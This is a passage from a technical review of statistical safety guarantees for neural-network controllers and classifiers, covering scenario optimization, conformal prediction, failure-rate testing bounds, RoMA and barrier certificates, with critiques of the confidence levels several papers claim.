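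Lin and Bansal's newer method tolerates some failures. For a given correction, they draw N states from the set that remains, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the k that fail. The one-variable discarding formula then gives ε. Their test case is a nine-dimensional system of three cars moving at constant speed, each with two position coordinates and a heading. By accepting 99.974 per cent safety instead of 99.999 per cent, they increased the assured volume from 0.56 to 0.81. If the states are drawn uniformly, the volume that may be unsafe inside the assured set grows nearly fortyfold.

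The unsafe states could also form a single connected patch, and a car starting there could crash every time. The guarantee depends on the simulator, because Lin and Bansal judge each state's safety by simulation.

They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which loosens the bound only slightly with this many samples. In one run, 731 of 3,684,118 states failed, or just under 0.020 per cent. The upper bound on the unsafe share is 0.021 per cent at 90 per cent confidence and about 0.027 per cent at β = 10⁻¹⁶. Such a small β also lets the engineer compare many corrections on the same samples, because the total β after trying a thousand would still be at most 10⁻¹³.

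When the network's errors are too widespread, no correction helps. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not assure any volume at 99.99 per cent safety. They retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving more weight to errors that made a state look safer than it was, and obtained an assured volume of 0.19. In the three-car problem, the same retraining raised the volume only from 0.782 to 0.80.

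### Conformal prediction gives the same bound

Lin and Bansal also derived their guarantee from split conformal prediction, a popular way of adding error ranges to a model's predictions. The user chooses a score that measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and calculates it for n examples the model has not seen in training. For a target error rate α, the user discards the k largest scores, where k is (n + 1)α − 1 rounded down, and takes the largest remaining score as a threshold. The error range for a new example contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold, and it misses the true answer with probability at most α.

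This is a scenario problem with one variable, the threshold, which must be at least as large as every score the user keeps. Lin and Bansal prove that scenario optimization and conformal prediction give the same threshold, and that the known distribution of conformal prediction's error rate matches the scenario formula with discarded samples.

With 999 examples and α = 0.01, the user discards the nine largest scores. The target error rate of 1 per cent is an average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn. By the equivalence, the scenario formula bounds the error rate for the sample actually drawn at about 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and at about 3.2 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. A safety case for one particular system should use these larger figures.

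O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, proved the link in both directions and recovered the standard scenario bounds from conformal prediction. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title extends the conformal interpretation to general designs with discarded samples, and describes this contribution as mainly interpretive. Because the two methods use the same mathematics, applying both to the same samples does not provide an independent check.

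### Certifying small regions during operation

One bound for the whole state space can exclude many safe states. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a rough global certificate with local ones that a drone computes in flight. In the paper's simulated race, the drone has to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first, and the joint state has twelve dimensions.

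For the global certificate, they draw 158 random pairs of nearby starting states, simulate both flights under the same commands, and record the largest gap between the flights at each time step. An earlier method used a Lipschitz constant of the drone's dynamics to bound this gap. They still use Lipschitz constants, which they take as given, to convert the gap into a possible loss of clearance or progress.

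With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, each time step's limit holds for at least 90 per cent of pairs. But the proof treats each step separately, and a safe flight may need all the limits to hold at once. If the 30 steps count as one problem with 30 variables, 158 samples guarantee only that all the limits hold for at least about 70 per cent of pairs.

When the drone is outside the global safe set, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on that set's boundary and simulates flights from 158 random states inside it. If any flight fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and repeats the test with new samples. If none fails, the drone uses its learned controller inside the ball. Otherwise, a slower backup controller tries to steer it back to a certified region. In tests from 500 starting states, this combination succeeded more often than any alternative Smith and colleagues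 tried.

The local guarantee is weak, because up to 10 per cent of a certified ball may still be unsafe. Smith and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 to keep the number of samples within the time available in flight. A β of 0.001 is also large for a check that the drone repeats so often. In their timing test, the local stage was active in about 670 of 1,423 control steps (47 per cent). With a 0.1 per cent chance of error each time, one false certificate would be unsurprising. The exact formula requires only 132 samples for ε = 0.1 and a β of 10⁻⁶, fewer than the 158 they drew, so they could have had much higher confidence without drawing more samples.

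Smith and colleagues also state that their bounds apply to the distributions they sampled from, not to the states the drone visits. The learned controller, the opponent and the switching rule all influence where the drone goes, so it may spend much of its time in the part of a ball that fails.

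## How small a failure probability can sampling establish?

Once a network is trained and nothing is left to fit, a statistical guarantee is based on counting failures in tests. Establishing a smaller failure probability takes more tests, and the levels required in aviation take an enormous number.

### Counting failures

If an engineer tests a network on N inputs drawn independently from a stated distribution and none fails, the one-variable scenario formula applies, with the failure probability p in place of ε. At 95 per cent confidence, it sets (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05. For small p, the left-hand side is close to e^(−Np), which gives

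p = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If k of the N tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson method gives bounds on the failure probability p. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5 per cent chance, and the corresponding lower bound is the p at which k or more failures would have that chance. A two-sided 95 per cent interval uses 2.5 per cent for each bound. The method uses the exact binomial formula, so it is valid for any N and p.

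Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and cruder. The true rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Nt²). For 10,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, t is 1.22 percentage points, however many tests failed. The upper bounds on p compare as follows:

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 1.27% |
| 5,000 | 50.8% | 51.2% |

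Hoeffding's bound is nearly as good when half the tests fail, but about 41 times larger when none do. Its advantage is that it also covers averages of scores between 0 and 1, where there are no failures to count. For small probabilities, though, the choice of formula matters a great deal:

| Bound to establish at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed (exact) | Clean tests needed (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
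| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

A single failure raises the exact requirement for establishing a failure probability of one in a billion from 3 billion tests to about 4.7 billion. The engineer also has to choose the number of tests, N, in advance and keep the network unchanged during testing. Repairing it after a failure produces a different network, so testing has to start over.

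### Butler and Finelli's argument

A small network that processes a million inputs a second would finish three billion tests in 50 minutes. Finding three billion independent inputs with known correct answers is much harder. Even a failure rate of one in a billion per input may be far too high for a system that runs continuously.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, analyzed the aviation case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The requirement is a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A flight controller that reads its inputs ten times a second makes 360,000 decisions in that time, so each may fail with a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that just met the requirement would run for over a million years on average before failing once in real-time testing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would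 take 114 years. Even at a million tests a second, establishing the per-decision limit by the rule of three would take 34 years of testing without a failure.

Faster testing makes slow systems practical to test. If a system makes one decision a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure falls to 16 days. But Butler and Finelli point out that flight controllers are not slow, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

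They also reject two shortcuts, the first of which is to extrapolate from the rate at which repairs improve a program. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. But independence is an assumption, and when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than it would predict. Butler and Finelli show how testing can miss this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur at a rate of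 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of the roughly 10⁻¹⁰ that independence predicts. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli write that in experiments on models that assume independence, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". The same is true of tests of an estimated Lipschitz constant.

Other specialists have largely accepted the arithmetic. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

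### Does prior evidence help?

Testing is rarely the only evidence of a system's reliability. Engineers may also have design reviews, proofs about parts of the system or the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but the answer then depends on the prior, the probabilities the engineer assigns before seeing those results. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this dependence. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

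Suppose the evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that a system never fails on the stated distribution. The least favourable prior places the other 10 per cent just above the bound b that the engineer wants to establish. After n clean tests, the confidence that p is at most b is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − b)ⁿ).

For b = 10⁻⁹, a million clean tests raise this confidence only from 90 to 90.01 per cent, so almost all of it still comes from the prior. Reaching 99 per cent takes 2.4 billion clean tests, compared with 4.6 billion without the prior evidence.

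Prior evidence helps more in limiting the chance that the network fails on the next input. After a million clean tests, the same 90 per cent belief that the network never fails limits that chance to about 4 in 100 million, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. A prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely gives about 1 in a million. But 90 per cent confidence that a large neural network never fails is hard to justify, because reviewers can't check its weights for mistakes the way they can check a program's code.

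### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling wastes nearly every test on inputs that are nowhere near failing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. With 10,000 inputs per round, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the distribution and compute the margin of each.
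2. Find the level that the lowest tenth of the margins fall below, and record a factor of 0.1.
3. Discard the other nine tenths, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin back above the level. The acceptance rule (Metropolis-Hastings) keeps the copies distributed like the original inputs that lie below the level.
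5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where inputs fail. Then multiply the recorded factors by the share of the last batch that fails.

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine rounds. If 100 steps are enough to make the copies independent, the procedure runs the network about 8 million times and has a typical error of about 9 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same accuracy.

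Webb and colleagues report that their method matched formal verification on benchmark problems and handled larger networks. It requires no Lipschitz constant, and it produces inputs that prove the network can fail.

If the network cannot fail, the levels never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, and report a failure probability of zero. They correctly reason that the final estimate would have been below the minimum, but the actual failure probability may be higher. They acknowledge that the method gives only a statistical estimate when it finds no violation.

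An isolated failure region can make the estimate far too low. Suppose margins fall gradually towards one failure region with probability 10⁻⁹, while a separate pocket of failures with probability 10⁻⁶ is surrounded by inputs with high margins. The first 10,000 inputs have a 99 per cent chance of missing the pocket. If they miss it, the first round discards everything around it, and small steps cannot reach it without passing through inputs excluded by the rule. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times too low. Repeating the procedure would probably give the same answer and seem to confirm it. Three million plain random tests would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the pocket.

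### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are common. It weights each failure by the input's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. An adversarial attack can show where to sample.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the network fails when the noise moves the input at least six standard deviations in one particular direction. The probability of failure is then about 10⁻⁹. If an attack finds the nearest failing input and the engineer centres the sampling there, half the samples fail, and about 700 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within 10 per cent.

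Suppose the attack missed a second failure region, five standard deviations away in the opposite direction, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The samples will almost never reach it, so the estimate is about 290 times too low, and the samples show no sign of the error. Importance sampling also scales poorly with the number of inputs, which is why Webb and colleagues avoid it.

Neither method, used this way, gives a guaranteed interval like Clopper-Pearson's. The spread between repeated runs measures only the variation among failures that the method can find. An engineer can recover a guarantee by drawing half the importance samples from the original distribution. If none of those N/2 samples fails, the rule of three gives a bound of 6/N, twice what plain testing would give for the same number of runs.

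### Mixing proof and probability

Another way to avoid billions of tests is to prove how the network behaves over whole regions and then calculate how likely the input is to fall in each region. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. Verifiers can prove that the margin stays above some linear function A · x + c throughout a box around an image. If the noise has a known distribution, it is easy to find a lower bound on the probability that this linear function is positive, and the same bound holds for the margin.

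For independent, symmetric noise of at most r per pixel, Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of at most

exp(−μ² / (2r²‖A‖²)),

where μ is the linear function's value at the original image and ‖A‖ is the Euclidean length of its list of slopes. A worst-case certificate has to assume that every pixel moves in the most harmful direction at once, while random changes mostly cancel. For 784 pixels with equal slopes, accepting a failure probability of 0.01 per cent should make the certified radius 6.5 times larger.

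The measured gain was much smaller, reaching 78.9 per cent on a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons but only 10.6 per cent on a seven-layer classifier for small photos. The linear bound has to hold over the whole box, and it becomes looser as the box grows. The paper's 99.99 per cent "confidence" is the share of the noise that is provably harmless. For bounded noise, the bound involves no sampling, so an unlucky draw cannot make it wrong.

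Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, drew random noise, checked that every sample kept its label, and searched for the largest radius that passed. For uniform noise, they certified radii up to nearly 50 times larger than PROVEN's at the same failure probability. For each radius tested, they set the chance that the guarantee was wrong at 1 in 100,000.

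A tighter proof requires dividing the problem. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the input space into boxes and use a verifier to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability that a Gaussian input lands in a box has an exact formula. Adding the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a proved lower bound on the probability of safety, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives a proved upper bound. Random samples only guide where to cut, so unlucky samples slow the method but don't invalidate its bounds.

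On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each, the resulting intervals were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide. For one network, Li and colleagues proved that between 2.8 and 7.7 per cent of inputs violate the property. The lower limit is useful because it proves that the network is unsafe and gives a minimum failure rate. The upper limits are far above one in a billion. The lowest is 1.5 per cent, which 200 random tests with no failures would also establish at 95 per cent confidence. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the intervals were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide.

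Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, instead split neurons into on and off cases, as ordinary verifiers do. This works better when the network has many inputs. Once every neuron in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the bounds are exact. They prove that the method is sound and always reaches an answer for ReLU networks. In their tests, the method had to decide whether a property held for at least 95 per cent of the noise. On a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, one version settled all 30 problems within the two-minute limit, while PROVEN settled 23 per cent of them.

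These results are still statistical, despite the proof of soundness. Each case requires the probability that a Gaussian input satisfies many linear conditions at once, which is slow to calculate exactly in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from 100,000 random samples. They report confidence above 99.99 per cent for nearly every answer, but their formula requires the true variance, and they use an estimate from the same samples instead. Running the network on 100,000 random inputs would give its failure rate to within 0.7 percentage points at 99.99 per cent confidence, without any branching. Unless the probabilities are calculated exactly, it is hard to see what the branching adds for a 95 per cent threshold.

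### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA, which Levy and Katz introduced in 2021, estimates very small failure probabilities by fitting a curve to sampled scores. It randomly changes one input many times and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class each time. If an Anderson-Darling test finds that these scores fit a normal distribution, RoMA calculates the share of the fitted distribution that lies above the failure threshold. If they don't fit, RoMA first transforms the scores to make them more normal, then tests again.

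A thousand samples are enough to fit a normal curve, which gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. All the information about events this rare comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is also bell-shaped, but its heavier tails put about 19,000 times as much probability above that threshold. The samples could also miss a rare, separate kind of failure, and the fit would still look perfect, as with CLEVER's extreme value fits.

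gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole class of inputs, such as images of pedestrians. It draws images at random, keeps those the network classifies correctly, runs RoMA on each and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far this average is likely to be from the average over all such images.

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl proposed using these tools for regulation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances a system must tolerate. The developer would then run gRoMA, and the system would pass if the upper bound was no higher than the authority's limit. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for disturbances such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They report no measured failure rate for the brake.

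### What would a regulator learn from the number?

Levy and Perl call the result a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate. They recommend using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, but do not report the resulting number, which is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even if the average failure probability comes out as zero. At a million images a second, that would take 73,000 years. A sharper inequality for averages would reduce the number to 4.6 billion, but each image would still need its own RoMA run. Hoeffding's inequality also accounts only for the choice of images, so any error in the fitted curves also affects the upper bound.

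The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much higher failure rates. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates were within 1 per cent of exact counts. On a language task with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44 per cent robustness when the true figure was 94.61 per cent, even though the scores failed the test for normality. These are good results for failure rates of several per cent, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times the proposed limit.

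The number also leaves out failures that a regulator would care about. gRoMA skips images that the network gets wrong even without a disturbance, so a braking system that missed 1 per cent of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still pass. Deliberate attacks are outside RoMA's scope. The limit is set per hour of driving, while RoMA measures failures per disturbed image. At ten images a second, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image could produce failures at up to 36,000 times the permitted hourly rate.

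Levy and Perl warn that sampling can miss a narrow, catastrophic region and "falsely certify" an unsafe system. They also warn that the guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normal, and suggest narrowing the range of disturbances in that case until the scores pass the test. The excluded disturbances, which may well matter most, then remain uncertified.

They propose that an authority should publish an acceptable failure rate before testing starts, which is sensible and does not depend on RoMA. They also argue that anyone could refute a certificate by repeating the test, but this would be difficult at such low probabilities. Even if the true failure rate were 1,000 times the certified rate, at one in a million, 100,000 new tests would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure.

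A regulator would learn more from knowing how many independent inputs the developer tested, what distribution they came from, and how many failed. Suppose a developer certifies a brake's failure probability as 10⁻⁹ after trying 1,000 disturbances on each of 1,000 images without seeing a failure. The million runs are not independent, because they come from only 1,000 images. By the rule of three, the brake could often fail on up to 0.3 per cent of pedestrian images. Only the assumed normal curve supports the claim that the true failure rate is millions of times lower.

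## What happens when a controller's safety argument uses an estimated constant?

A controller picks a machine's next action from its current state, such as its position and speed. Each action affects the next state, so a controller may keep returning to the few states where it fails. A bound on the share of unsafe states doesn't rule this out, so engineers often want a guarantee for every state. They can check only finitely many states, and use a Lipschitz constant L to extend each check to nearby states.

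### Bounding the error of a learned model

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to robots whose equations of motion nobody knows. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and the control input. Engineers can measure the model error, here the gap between the real and predicted next states, at recorded data points, and its Lipschitz constant L limits it everywhere else:

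model error ≤ L · b + e.

Here b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point. In a one-dimensional example, L is 0.192, b is 0.363 and e is 0.116, so the error is at most 0.186. If the true L were twice as large, the bound would rise to 0.256.

The region, called the trusted domain, consists of all points within a distance r of selected training points. To keep the robot inside it, the method requires L to be below 1 and r to be above e/(1 − L). With e = 0.1, r must exceed 0.2 if L is 0.5, and 1 if L is 0.9. If the estimate of L is too low, the error bound will be too small, and the robot may also drift out of the domain, where there is no bound.

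A feedback rule stops errors from building up. At each step, the controller applies the input that would bring the robot exactly to the next planned state if the model were perfect. The real robot lands within the error bound of that state, and the controller corrects again. A plan is safe if no obstacle lies within the error bound of any planned state. The rule works only for robots with at least as many control inputs as state variables.

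Knuth and colleagues estimate L with Wood and Zhang's method, which fits an extreme value distribution to the steepest slopes between random pairs of points. They then add a confidence margin of 1.96 standard errors for a target probability ρ of 0.975.

### Is the claimed probability right?

The argument depends on L and two other constants, one for each of two parts of the learned model. If each estimate is high enough with probability ρ, and the samples are independent, all three are high enough with probability ρ³. For ρ = 0.975, ρ³ is 92.7 per cent.

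The assumption of independence makes little difference. The union bound, which adds up the chances of error whether or not the errors are independent, gives 1 − 3 × 0.025, or 92.5 per cent. In the quadrotor and robot-arm tests, one part of the model was known exactly, so only two constants had to be estimated and the union bound gives 95 per cent.

The other 7.3 per cent is the chance that at least one constant is too low, in which case the guarantee would not hold for any plan made with that model. It is not the share of trips that end in a crash. The probability that the guarantee holds does not fall as the robot runs for longer, which is an advantage over methods that give a separate probability for each trip.

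The safety argument depends on whether ρ is right for a single constant. Knuth and colleagues note that it holds only in the limit, as the number of pairs in each batch goes to infinity. One test on the arm was far from that limit. It used 275 samples to estimate L, which gives at most 137 independent pairs across all the batches. The arm has seven joints and seven control inputs, so each point has 14 coordinates. Even for a linear function, the steepest of 137 random pairs in 14 dimensions typically has only about 70 per cent of the true slope. The fit has to extrapolate the rest, yet the confidence margin was about 1 per cent of the estimate.

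The search for a trusted domain weakens ρ further. The algorithm picks a value of r, estimates L, and tries a larger r if the resulting error bound is too big. If the estimate is too low, the error bound is smaller, so the search is more likely to stop there. Estimating L again on fresh samples after fixing the domain would remove this bias.

### Results in simulation

In all the tests, the robots stayed within the error bound:

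| Simulated system | Runs | Error bound | Worst measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Robot arm, no obstacles | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm, with obstacles | 20 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

For comparison, Knuth and colleagues ran a standard planner that used a learned model without checking where the model was reliable. Its plans left the region covered by data, and the quadrotor and the arm both hit obstacles. With the new method, the quadrotor avoided the obstacles on all 500 plans, and the arm did so on all 20.

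The 500 clean flights show with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate for that obstacle course is at most 0.6 per cent, by the rule of three. The 20 clean arm runs give a much weaker bound of 14 per cent for the arm. In one of those runs, the error reached 96 per cent of its limit, so a slightly larger model error would have broken the guarantee. The arm's collision check was also incomplete because it tested only random positions around each planned state.

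### Noise and tests on real robots

The 2020 method fails on a real machine with noise. Two measurements from almost the same state can give different results, and the slope is that difference divided by the distance between the states. As the distance shrinks, the slope grows without limit, so no finite L exists.

In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022), Knuth, Chou and colleagues use the size of the error instead of its slope. They train a second network to predict the largest error at each state and input. They then use extreme value theory to estimate the largest amount by which the real error exceeds that prediction, and add this amount to every prediction. This requires the noise to have a finite maximum, which rules out Gaussian noise.

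The new method still uses a Lipschitz constant, but for a function built from trained networks, where noise is not a problem. It estimates five constants by extreme value theory. If each were high enough with a probability of 97.5 per cent, then by the union bound all five would be high enough with a probability of at least 87.5 per cent.

In tests on a small CrazyFlie quadrotor and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, the method's guarantees reportedly held on both. Methods that ignored the model error and the noise were unsafe. These tests are better evidence than a simulation because real robots have sources of error that nobody programmed in. But a robot that follows its plan closely visits only a small part of the trusted domain, while the estimated constants have to be valid in all of it.

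### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that the robot is safe without predicting its path. The certificate is a function B of the robot's state that is lower at every possible starting state than at any unsafe state. If B cannot increase as the robot moves, the robot can never get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

With random noise, B may sometimes rise, so the certificate limits its average rise instead. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use three conditions on a function that is never negative:

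- B is at most 1 at every starting state.
- B is at least λ at every unsafe state.
- From any state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

After H steps, the average of B is at most 1 + cH. The probability of having reached an unsafe state by then is at most (1 + cH)/λ.

One of their examples is a simulated car that should stay in its lane. They find a barrier with λ = 14.04 and c = 0.57, which gives a safety probability of at least 80 per cent over three steps, or 0.3 seconds. The car covers 1.5 metres in that time and starts at least 5.5 metres from the unsafe zone, so the true probability is practically 100 per cent. The 80 per cent bound is therefore very cautious, even if the barrier is valid.

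### From sampled states to every state

The conditions have to hold at infinitely many states, and the third involves dynamics that the engineer does not know. Salamati and colleagues therefore impose the conditions only at N random states and observe what the system does next from each one. They look for the polynomial B that satisfies the conditions by the largest margin s, where every condition holds by at least s at every sampled state.

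Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, supply the step from the samples to every state. It combines scenario optimization with a Lipschitz constant:

1. By the scenario theorem, with confidence 1 − β, the conditions hold with room s on all but a share ε of the states.
2. Suppose that at some state the room falls short of s by an amount t. If the conditions change by at most L per unit of distance, the room also falls short of s at every state within t/L of it.
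3. Those states form a ball of radius t/L. Its share of the distribution cannot exceed ε, which limits the radius to some value r.
4. So t is at most L · r. If s is at least L · r, the conditions hold at every state.

This removes the violation probability ε from the guarantee, but it requires a stricter test and a valid constant L.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, n, because a ball of radius r covers a share of the space proportional to rⁿ. Halving r therefore takes about 2ⁿ times as many samples. Multiplying L by a safety factor of 5 while keeping the same margin means dividing r by 5, which multiplies the number of samples by 125 for three variables and by 15,625 for six. This gives engineers a strong incentive to use the smallest L they can defend.

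Using a proved constant can require many samples even with one variable. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues' shorter paper, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), proves that L is at most 2,160 for a heated room, using assumed limits on the dynamics and the barrier. They calculate that they need 1,018,779 sampled temperatures, but this leaves out the length of the temperature range, which is 13 degrees. The formula in their longer paper includes it and would require about 13 million samples. The barrier they found is never steeper than about 3.1, so most of these samples are needed only because the bound is loose.

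### What does the stated confidence leave out?

In the longer paper, Salamati and colleagues let the engineer estimate L from data with Wood and Zhang's method, and they do so in all three examples. They use the endpoint of the fitted curve without the confidence margin that Knuth and colleagues add. Even if the fit worked perfectly, this estimate would be too low about half the time.

The stated final confidence is 1 − 3β − β_s, where 3β covers the random choice of states in three regions and β_s covers the error from averaging over the noise. No term covers the chance that the estimate of L is too low. In the lane-keeping example, the stated confidence is 90 per cent, the estimate of L is 10, and the proof fails if the true value is above about 10.3. If the estimator had a 5 per cent chance of underestimating L by that much, the confidence would fall to 85 per cent.

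In these examples, anyone can check part of the estimate. The conditions include B itself, so L must be at least as large as the steepest slope of B, and the published results reveal how steep B is:

| Example | L used | Highest L the proof allows | Steepest slope of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heated rooms | 1.5 | 1.75 | about 4.7 |
| Lane keeping | 10 | 10.3 | about 5.5 |
| Heater controller | 12 | 20 | at least 1,200 |

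The lane-keeping estimate was high enough. Only the condition on the average rise of B depends on the car's motion, and the simulated car's equations also keep its slope below 5.5.

The other two estimates were too low. For the heater controller, B has to be at most 1 at 23 °C and at least 4,817 at 27 °C, so it must rise by about 1,200 per degree on average, but the L in use was 12. For the three rooms, B has a slope of about 2.6 where one room has just reached the unsafe temperature of 29 °C and the others are at 17 °C, which is more than the proof allows. B is steepest when all three rooms are at 30 °C, though that is far from the point where the conditions are tight. With L at 4.7, the three-room example would need roughly 115 million sampled states instead of 6 million.

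The two systems may well be safe, but the proof does not justify the stated confidence of 99 per cent for the rooms and 95 per cent for the heater. The same paper contains much better evidence for the heater. Salamati and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the controller, and all stayed in the comfort zone. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure is at most 0.03 per cent for starting temperatures like those simulated. The barrier certificate was supposed to bound this probability at 20 per cent.

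These errors were avoidable because an engineer can calculate the steepest slope of a known polynomial exactly. Only the condition on the average rise needs an estimate, because it depends on the unknown dynamics.

There is also a gap in how the proof uses β_s, which bounds the chance of a large averaging error at one state. The proof requires accurate averages at all the sampled states at once, and there are 6 million of them in the first two examples. Adding up this bound over all those states would give a number far above 1. The gap probably matters little in those examples, because the allowance for averaging error is about 14 standard deviations and averages of many draws rarely deviate that much.

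Other papers have the same missing term. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) offers a "correctness guarantee" for networks of infinitely many connected subsystems, and includes an algorithm that estimates two Lipschitz constants for each subsystem from data. Even a tiny chance of error in each estimate would make at least one error almost certain, unless many subsystems are identical and a few estimates cover them all.

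### Sampling densely only near the boundary

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) proves that a controller never takes the system out of a safe set, using fewer samples where there is more room for error. Its barrier h is negative inside the set and zero on the boundary. Samples have to be close together near the boundary, where a small step in the wrong direction is enough to leave the set, but they can be farther apart deep inside, where h can rise a good deal without reaching zero.

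They divide the set into layers by the value of h and calculate the spacing each layer needs. In one version of their two-dimensional example, samples near the boundary have to be within about 0.004 of every state. Where h is −0.5, a distance of 0.11 is enough, and the same area needs about 800 times fewer samples. The savings were large for all three settings of the method:

| Uniform sampling | Sampling by layer |
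|---|---|
| 2,788,210 | 273,676 |
| 2,294,426 | 139,697 |
| 2,064,837 | 111,581 |

Mulagaleti and Del Prete use a general inequality for averages to bound the share of bad states after N clean samples. The exact formula for zero failures would further reduce the number of samples needed. At 99 per cent confidence, it needs only about 37 per cent as many.

The spacing depends on the Lipschitz constants of h and of the controlled system. Since h is a neural network with known weights, established methods can bound its constant. For the system's constant, the paper suggests taking the steepest slope among many sampled pairs. It correctly describes the result as a lower bound, but the theorem needs an upper bound. The estimate is 1.43. If the true value were 2, the samples in the last row would have to be about 26 per cent closer together, which takes 1.8 times as many samples in two dimensions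 and six times as many in six. Sampling by layer helps, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension.

### Sampling whole trajectories

In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) sample complete runs of the system rather than cover the state space. They train a neural network as the barrier and record which runs determined the result. If only a few did, the violation probability is low, as in non-convex scenario optimization. The guarantee is weaker than that of the older barrier methods because it covers most new runs instead of every state.

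They compared their method with an older one on a two-dimensional model of a jet engine. The older method took 85 minutes and 257,149 sampled states to give 99 per cent confidence that the barrier is valid everywhere. The new method took about 6 minutes and 1,000 runs to give the same confidence that the barrier fails on at most 1.5 per cent of new runs. On a four-dimensional system, the older method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples and still give practically no confidence. With 100 runs, the new method showed that the violation probability was at most 21 per cent.

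Testing alone can give a tighter bound on the share of unsafe runs, and it does not require a barrier. If 1,000 fresh runs are all safe, the engineer can say with 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.46 per cent of runs are unsafe. Rickard and colleagues consider the barrier useful both as a proxy for safety and as a step towards designing controllers.

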